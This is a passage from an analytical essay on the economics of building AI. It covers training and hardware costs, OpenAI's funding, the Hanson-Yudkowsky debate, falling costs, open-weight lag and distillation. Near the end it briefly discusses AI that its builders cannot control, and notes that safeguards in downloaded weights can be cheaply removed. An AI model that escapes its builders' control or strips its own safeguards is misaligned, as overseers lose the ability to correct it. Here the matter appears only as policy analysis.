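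Staff are the other large expense. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total development cost, while energy made up only 2 to 6%.

Somebody also has to buy the machines. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, twenty times the $40 million charged to the training run. Adding the two figures would be wrong, because the rest of the hardware's value remained available for other work. But for a developer that can't rent, the $800 million is a better measure of the barrier to entry.

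### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek seemed to have avoided the high cost of developing a frontier model. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which many readers took to be the cost of building such a model.

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. It calculated the cost by multiplying those hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The calculation covers the final run, including the last stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

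R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, was built by further training V3's base model. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that September that this additional training had cost about $294,000. People who quote this as the cost of R1 leave out the cost of training the base model.

If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This is guesswork, because DeepSeek's share may have been quite different. The company also started with resources from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

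DeepSeek's V3 was still much cheaper to train than GPT-4, whose final run would have cost perhaps $80 million at rental prices, or fourteen times as much. But V3 appeared 21 months later, and DeepSeek was catching up with the frontier rather than advancing it. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the standard rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per training token, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released seven months after V3, took about 150 times as much. DeepSeek therefore supports the prediction that building powerful AI would become cheap, but only for capabilities that others have already reached, and its backers were not poor.

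### Installations one can see from space

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that only a lack of knowledge kept people from building dangerous AI, not the need for a large, visible installation. The leading developers now depend on some of the largest installations in the world. *Sovereign by necessity?* treats a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips as the basic unit of frontier computing in 2026. Such a cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

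The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its capacity at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips and expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice that by January 2028. Even a state-backed industry can struggle to match this scale. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which would be about 105,000 H100s.

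These sites are also physically visible, and Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that all the AI data centres in the world could draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State at peak demand. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the leading chips. Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium was meant to show that AI had no such bottleneck.

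In April 2026, Axios expected the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, to spend almost $700 billion on AI capital projects that year. According to Epoch AI, five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Only part of this capital spending goes toward building frontier models. Much of the hardware is used to serve customers, recommend videos and advertisements, or do work for other companies. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10 to 15%, and only about half of that went into research and training, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip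 Users explorer* (2026).

Developers can also rent computing hardware instead of buying it, but renting is still very expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Anthropic has agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

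The 2008 statement is therefore wrong about the frontier. It is more accurate for older levels of capability, because the installation they require shrinks every year, whereas uranium still can't be enriched in a small workshop. According to Epoch AI, a developer with computing power equal to a million H100s could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A run of that size no longer needs an exceptional building. Satellite images can also show a data centre without showing what its tenants are training there.

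### How OpenAI came to need billions

OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its backers had committed $1 billion, but it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. In emails that OpenAI published in March 2024, during a legal dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk, Musk urged his colleagues to announce far more than the $100 million they had planned to raise, because he thought that figure would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

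In early 2017, OpenAI's founders tried to estimate how much computation it might take to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, much more than they thought a non-profit could raise. They and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

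In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, much faster than Moore's Law. That December, Musk wrote to his former colleagues at OpenAI that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and capped first-round investors' profits at 100 times their investment. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers in the coming years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

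OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it had an interest in showing that Musk had accepted the need for a for-profit company. But the public statements of 2018 and 2019 match the emails on costs. They also show that OpenAI bet on scale before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in 2020.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is about $137 million a day, roughly what OpenAI's non-profit had received in total from its donors.

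### The argument over project size

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about what sort of project would produce powerful AI. Hanson expected it to come from a broad industry. He thought large insights were rare and most useful tools depended on thousands of small improvements that accumulate across a whole community of builders and users. He also thought designs become more alike as a technology matures, so one firm's improvements become useful to others. He therefore expected AI to speed up the whole economy without any one project getting far ahead. In his view, AI had advanced mainly when hardware became cheap enough for people to apply old methods on a larger scale.

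Yudkowsky thought that a small project might be the first to build human-level AI. He guessed that this would take about ten more deep insights, perhaps only one or two of them important. He thought AI designs differed so much that an improvement to one would be hard to transfer to another, so whoever found it would keep the advantage. He also expected hardware to matter little. He roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. He did not rule out that a large agency with huge computers would succeed first, but he thought AI depended mostly on algorithms.

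The small project in this debate would succeed because its members understood intelligence better than anyone else, unlike the careless project that people associate with the early prediction. Yudkowsky's own institute hoped to be the first kind. In the model above, the two kinds lie at opposite ends of the same curve. Yudkowsky thought both were possible, but so far the most capable systems have moved towards heavy computation.

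Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky's picture of a small group looked even less plausible than it had in 2008. AI projects already cost billions and negotiated for vast amounts of computing power. Several laboratories had methods of roughly equal quality, and none had got far ahead through cleverness. In his view, they differed mostly in how much money they were willing to bet. He expected budgets and teams to keep growing and clever ideas to matter less over time. He accepted that the prediction was not yet settled, but thought the direction was clear.

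His opponents replied that in software, teams of ten have often outperformed teams of a thousand. DeepMind and OpenAI had been small newcomers, and a few million dollars is not hard to raise in the technology sector. They also thought that a team with exclusive access to good AI programming tools might overtake much larger rivals. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, it credited nearly 300 contributors. One of the opponents accepted the size of that team as evidence against his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within a year of the frontier.

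A detailed 2023 scoring of the 2008 debate came out slightly in Hanson's favour. Hanson was right about the importance of hardware, and right that AI designs would converge and improvements would spread from one system to another. Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson had found promising. He also did better in expecting AI to arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. It was much harder to decide who was right about the number of insights needed for AI, because neither man had said exactly what would count as one.

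Readers disputed some of these verdicts. Some doubted that Hanson had expected anything like today's general-purpose models, since he had stressed how much separate knowledge each task would require. Others thought researchers in 2008 could have gone a long way with their existing hardware if they had been given modern research papers. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, blaming the enormous use of computation on researchers' limited abilities rather than on anything fundamental in computer science. This is hard to refute, because nobody knows what much better researchers would have done, and it also fits the substitution claim. But anyone who relied on his 2008 statements about hardware would have been badly surprised by the next fifteen years.

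Hanson was also only partly right. A broad industry does supply the chips, buildings, electricity and ideas, and improvements spread quickly through it. But only a handful of companies can afford to train the best models, so development of the most capable systems is more concentrated than he suggested.

Money and staff have also grown at different rates. GPT-3 had 25 credited contributors and GPT-4 had 284, about eleven times as many, while the cost of hardware over the whole development rose from $4 million to $90 million, more than twenty times as much, as Cottier and colleagues found. Contributor lists are a crude measure, because many of the people on them do only a little work on the model. (Gemini's list had 941 names.)

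A small laboratory can still be well funded. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after he left OpenAI, told Reuters in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion, when it had ten employees. That team would be small by Hanson's and Yudkowsky's standards but not poor, so it would support the idea of a small project but not the strong reading of the early prediction. The size of recent budgets also doesn't rule out a cheaper method that nobody has found yet, which is why the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes still defends the idea that a small team could succeed.

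## How fast a given capability becomes cheaper to build

In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in computing. By 2021 it cost $5. GPT-3, a language model, took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses these examples to show that the price of a fixed capability falls while the price of the best one rises. The early prediction about poorly funded actors concerns the price of a fixed capability. These figures are for training a model from scratch and exclude downloading a finished one, which costs next to nothing but doesn't involve building a model.

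### More builders and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Chips turn money into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

*p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*

Here *i* is the money invested, *fₕ* is hardware price-performance, *fₐ* is algorithmic efficiency and *p* is the performance of the finished model. Better chips or algorithms have both an access effect, meaning that a given level of performance costs less, and a performance effect, meaning that a given sum of money buys more performance.

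Suppose a company has $100 million for a training run, a smaller firm has $1 million and an individual has $10,000, and these budgets never change. Suppose also that a certain capability costs $400 million to build today, and that the cost of building any given capability falls fourfold every year. The company can afford it after one year, the firm after a little over four, and the individual after less than eight. By then the company's budget buys a model that would have cost $4 trillion at the start. The individual can build what the company could build nearly seven years earlier, but still has one ten-thousandth of the company's budget.

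This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Pilz and colleagues relax both assumptions, and both changes favour the largest developers, which have raised their budgets much faster than anyone else and publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

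Small developers do catch up on tasks where there is little room left for improvement. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can't do noticeably better at that task now.

### From $100 million to $10,000

If hardware gives *h* times as much computation per dollar each year, and algorithms need *a* times less computation each year for the same result, then

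*cost after t years = cost today / (h × a)^t*

The time until the cost falls to a budget *B* is therefore

*t = ln(cost today / B) / ln(h × a)*

A builder with $10,000 can afford a capability that costs $100 million today only after its cost falls by a factor of 10,000. If hardware improves at 1.4× a year, the wait depends on algorithmic progress as follows.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined fall in cost per year | Years until the cost is $10,000 |
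|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4× | 27.4 |
| 3× | 4.2× | 6.4 |
| 6× | 8.4× | 4.3 |
| 60× | 84× | 2.1 |

The row without algorithmic progress is closest to Yudkowsky's original argument, which relied on Moore's Law. With hardware progress alone, an individual would have to wait more than a generation. Better algorithms make his prediction much more urgent than Moore's Law alone would. The exact hardware rate matters little by comparison. Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.49× would shorten the wait at 3× algorithmic progress by only about three months.

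These costs cover only the final training run. A builder who also had to pay for experiments might need ten times as much, which would add a delay of 1.6 years at a combined rate of 4.2× a year, or about half a year at 84×. That delay is fairly small, and most of the uncertainty comes from the algorithmic rate, because published estimates of it differ greatly.

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from models that differ in size, data and method all at once. They also don't all measure the same thing.

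The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months for models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year (range 1.8× to 6.3×), which people usually round to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists it alongside an estimate of about 3× based on the prices of open models and a guess of about 4× by Amodei.

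*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. Ho and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. Computation appeared to help the Llama 3.1 models much less than the earlier ones, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to algorithms when the calculation uses Llama 3.1. The yearly factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 result less. Across all three generations, the plausible range is 1 to 50.

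Unlike the other estimates, the highest one measures how quickly followers catch up. A researcher at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tracked the least training compute that any model had used to reach each score on a common index. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that this minimum fell by 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because followers benefit from the leaders' work. The estimate also includes improvements in the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out.

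The cheap-entry claim depends on the rate of catch-up, but the 60× estimate is fragile. In the full post, the yearly gain ranges from 2× at one score to almost 30,000× at another. The 60× figure is an average weighted by the researcher's subjective judgment, and the median is 16×. Readers objected that newer models may score higher partly because they were trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training because they use more computation for each answer. One critic suspected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used a lot of computation inefficiently and were therefore easy to beat. The critic withdrew that objection after the researcher removed both models and still found an average of 44× and a median of 16×. The critic also agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the computation needed to reach one particular score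 would fall roughly thirteenfold in a year. The researcher forecast 20× for the next year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

Some of this speed comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the catch-up rate overstates what a small developer could do alone. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, even in the slower estimates, most of the gain might come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

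### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

The formula above also assumes that a better algorithm helps a small training run as much as a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) and found that it is often false.

They started from the 2024 study's finding that language-model training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Then they trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most saved less than half the computation, and their gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7×, but the innovations achieved only 7.9× when combined. After adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the researchers could account for a gain of about 76× at small scale, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

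Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older network design that processes text one token at a time, with transformers. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 350× by extrapolating to a 2023 training run. Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to the balance between model size and text also matters more in large runs. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped rich developers more than poor ones.

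The largest network in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for big runs are extrapolated from much smaller ones. The conclusion also applies less clearly to today's small builders. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $10,000 rents about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP on H100 chips, about half of what Gundlach and colleagues count as a typical notable run of 2023. An individual with that budget therefore already gets most of the benefit of the transformer.

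Future gains are less certain. In the 6.4-year case, chips contribute only a factor of 8.7 to the ten-thousandfold fall in cost. Algorithms have to supply the rest by achieving the same result with about 1/1,150 of the original operations. If the next important innovation, like the transformer, works best in very large runs, small builders will wait longer than the times in the table.

### Retraining GPT-2

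OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, reported training a model that scored higher than GPT-2 on the same set of 22 tests (quoted in Willison, 2026). Training took about three hours on a single machine with eight H100s and cost $73. The price had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year. *NanoChat*, a later summary of his project, gives two hours and $48, which implies about 2.6× a year. It puts the cost at about $15 on spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount.

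In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy attributes the savings to better chips, software, algorithms and data, and he expects the price to fall further. The 2.5× annual fall in cost includes the hardware gain. If chips improved 1.4× a year, everything else improved only about 1.8×, well below the usual estimate of 3×. At the table's combined rate of 4.2×, retraining GPT-2 would now cost about $2. GPT-2 is only one model, and a very small one by current standards, but the slow rate is what one would expect if small runs benefit less from new methods.

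### Training without a large building

One rented machine is enough to train GPT-2. Larger models need many machines, but these can be in different places. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. In decentralised training, each participant trains a copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of the changes, so an internet connection is fast enough.

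Participants on three continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, and the start-up Prime Intellect released it in November 2024. Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable machines could join the training run, which its developers called the largest of this kind so far. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's V3 took about seven times as much, and Grok 4 about a thousand times.

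Decentralised training therefore supports the cheap-entry claim that no large installation is needed, at least for models well behind the frontier. It offers weaker support for the claim that an ordinary budget is enough, because participants still have to do all the computation, which would cost about $770,000 on rented H100s. A group can share that cost, but the machines involved are data-centre hardware rather than home computers.

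### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

So far, small builders have only been able to match what the leaders could do years earlier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this delay will matter less over time, because extra computation brings smaller and smaller improvements.

They compare a builder who always spends $1,000 with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.57 times as much every year. Hardware improves at 1.4× a year and algorithms at 2.8× for both. The loss of each model follows the kind of scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues found:

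*L = 1,070 / C^0.155 + 1.7*

where *C* is computation adjusted for better algorithms. The leader approaches the limit of 1.7 first, so for a while the gap between the two models grows. Then the leader has little left to gain and the small builder catches up. With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, falls to 0.09 after ten and is about 0.01 after twenty. After ten years the leader is spending some 336,000 times as much as the small builder. After twenty, a single training run would cost more than $100 trillion, so the leader's spending would have to stop growing at this rate long before then. Slower growth in spending would give the leader even less of an advantage.

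The timing is much less certain than the direction. With the flatter scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier work, the gap would take about a decade to peak. The evidence from real models is also inconclusive. The researchers did not know how much computation went into many of the models, so they used parameter count as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing.

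They also acknowledge that the argument depends on models learning from a fixed body of human text. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, and train models on data that models generate. A rich developer may then be teaching its model different skills rather than slightly improving the same ones.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, raises a more basic objection. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. If the measure has no upper limit and performance grows regularly, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. The same two models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another.

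Suppose one model gets 99% of its steps right and another gets 99.9%. This small difference matters on long tasks. If a task fails whenever any step fails, the first model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and the second a task of about 693. Each halving of the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, so the rich developer can keep extending the length of task its model completes, even as both models' single-step scores approach 100%.

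Both measures describe something real. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no use to somebody who only wants to beat people, though it still helps against other programs. When the reward goes to whoever performs best, as it often does in financial trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a lot.

Fogelson and colleagues also consider what would happen if leading developers kept their best methods secret. Small builders would catch up more slowly. On a measure with an upper limit, they would still catch up eventually, as long as some progress continued to reach everyone. That might take so long that the prospect would do little to reassure a small company or worry a government.

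### Fixed dangers and moving ones

How much these falling costs support the cheap-entry claim depends on the danger. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. A model of that quality now costs less than $50 to train, and hardly anyone would consider it a threat. Other capabilities might stay dangerous even as the leading models improve. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that can reliably guide a novice through key steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. Once a model can do this, most of the harm becomes possible, however much better the leading models are by then. The table of waiting times applies directly to such a capability and also shows how long a government has to prepare.

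Some dangerous capabilities may be inexpensive to build from the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed. At the rental price used above, that much computation now costs about $160. They think similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. That person would still have to find the right data and know what to do with the result.

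Other dangers depend on what defenders can do. A program that finds weaknesses in software is less useful to an attacker if a better program has already found them and the owners have fixed them. Large developers can help defenders because they have stronger models and can run far more copies. In such cases, an attacker with a five-year-old capability may achieve very little. Defense may be harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

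It's harder to place Yudkowsky's own concern, an AI that its builders cannot control. If well-behaved systems can contain a badly behaved one, the level of capability that is dangerous rises as the frontier advances, and a small builder's model matters less when stronger and safer models already exist. If a single uncontrolled system above some level of capability is enough for a catastrophe, the least careful builder who can afford to reach that level matters most, and caution at the frontier would only delay the danger. Pilz and colleagues consider a leading developer that recognises a model as uncontrollable and decides not to deploy it. The cost of building such a model would keep falling, so more and more people would be able to build one and could choose to deploy it.

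## How released models, copying and cheap inference pass capability on

Once a richer developer has built a model, someone with a small budget can download it, train another model on its answers, or pay to use it, instead of waiting for training to get cheaper. Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2008 texts don't describe any of these routes.

In the small model introduced earlier, a builder needed an understanding of at least *U(B × p)*. The developer of a released AI model has already met that requirement and paid for the computation. People who use the AI model hardly need to understand how it works, and people who alter it need some engineering skill and a little computing time. A capability can therefore reach poor and careless people even if only rich companies can build it.

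### Who trains the models that anyone can download

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, that comes to about $16 million for the final run alone. The same calculation gives about $9 million for Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released three months earlier. Anyone can download either model for free.

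Nearly all the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 come from China, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The American exceptions include Nvidia's Nemotron and, since December, Amazon's Ergo. A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion helps support Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai has reportedly reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. These companies are not poor, but the leaders have far more money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

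Companies give away expensive models for different reasons. According to RedMonk, Nvidia wants to sell chips, IBM sells consulting around its models, and Alibaba and Google hope to draw customers to their clouds. China's government sees open-weight models as a way to lead the world in AI by 2030. A start-up such as Moonshot has no chip or cloud business to subsidise its models, so it has less reason to keep releasing them. Some companies also follow the trend. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

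A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse of downloaded copies, ban their users or withdraw them, and people can cheaply remove the safeguards it trained into the weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before offering it as a download. It monitors requests on its own service, but this doesn't cover people who run the model elsewhere.

### How many months behind

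Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It compares models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, then averages the gaps between the two dates.

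The average lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled test results, and it counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must instead have the higher score in the main estimate, the average lag rises to six months.

Even six months may understate the lag. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. On private tests the lag may be almost twice as long, though some of the difference could come from hosting companies that run open models badly. Epoch AI also can't score models that closed developers haven't released. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably publishes a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic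 often take months. If so, comparing public releases would make the lag look much shorter than it is.

The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag shows no clear trend across earlier releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

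SemiAnalysis offers an explanation for the lack of a trend. A leading laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as training models to reason at length. The others then work out what it did and catch up, until the next advance reopens the gap. An average over several years would hide these swings.

A specific test is more useful than a general index for measuring dangerous capabilities. The best one for hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. They ranged from tasks suited to a technically minded novice to tasks suited to an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro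 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps. One network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been at the frontier on cyber. AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

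AISI regards the results from the networks as weaker evidence because it used only a few of them, and none had active defenders. AISI also didn't try to find the setup that would get the most out of the open models, so they may be somewhat better than they appeared. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. The results don't show whether open models will match those jumps as quickly.

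Later results suggest open models haven't caught up yet. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and found it better at offensive cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, The Decoder reported. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so the longer lag isn't limited to hacking.

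### Learning from another model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger "teacher" and collects its answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then trains a "student" to predict those answers token by token. This is ordinary gradient training, but the text consists of worked examples of exactly the skill the developer wants. (Strictly speaking, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which outsiders usually can't see.)

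The developer usually starts with an open-weight model as the student and uses the teacher to alter it. DeepSeek did this with R1 as the teacher and models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family as students. Epoch AI reports their scores on two sets of math problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
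| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The two largest students keep most of R1's ability in mathematics but rather less of its ability in science. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train the base model. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the 4 billion tokens costs about $540 in rented computing for the 14-billion-parameter student and about $1,200 for the largest. Generating R1's answers costs extra, but an individual could afford the training.

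However, a distilled model that does well on one kind of test may lack its teacher's general ability. Epoch AI's Anson Ho found that distillation reduced the pre-training computation needed by a factor of several on GPQA and several hundred or more on MATH, a gap he finds suspicious. Small distilled models often lack factual knowledge because they have fewer parameters to store it in. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match it on all tasks. To reason well in many different settings, a model also seems to need reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which requires its developer to build practice tasks and pay for the computation. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computation several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

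How much the leading Chinese developers owe to copying other models became a political dispute in 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it took to train R1's student models. Google complained that somebody had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its reasoning, according to Fast Company Middle East. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, @IT reports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. The signatories included Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed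 models.

Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Z.ai, which wasn't one of the three companies Anthropic named, says GLM-5.3 improved entirely because it trained GLM-5.2's base model further, with more varied tasks and more computation. Interconnects finds this believable. A company can copy answers but not the practice environments or the software for running them at scale. It can buy some environments, though, and American data companies reportedly sell to Chinese laboratories.

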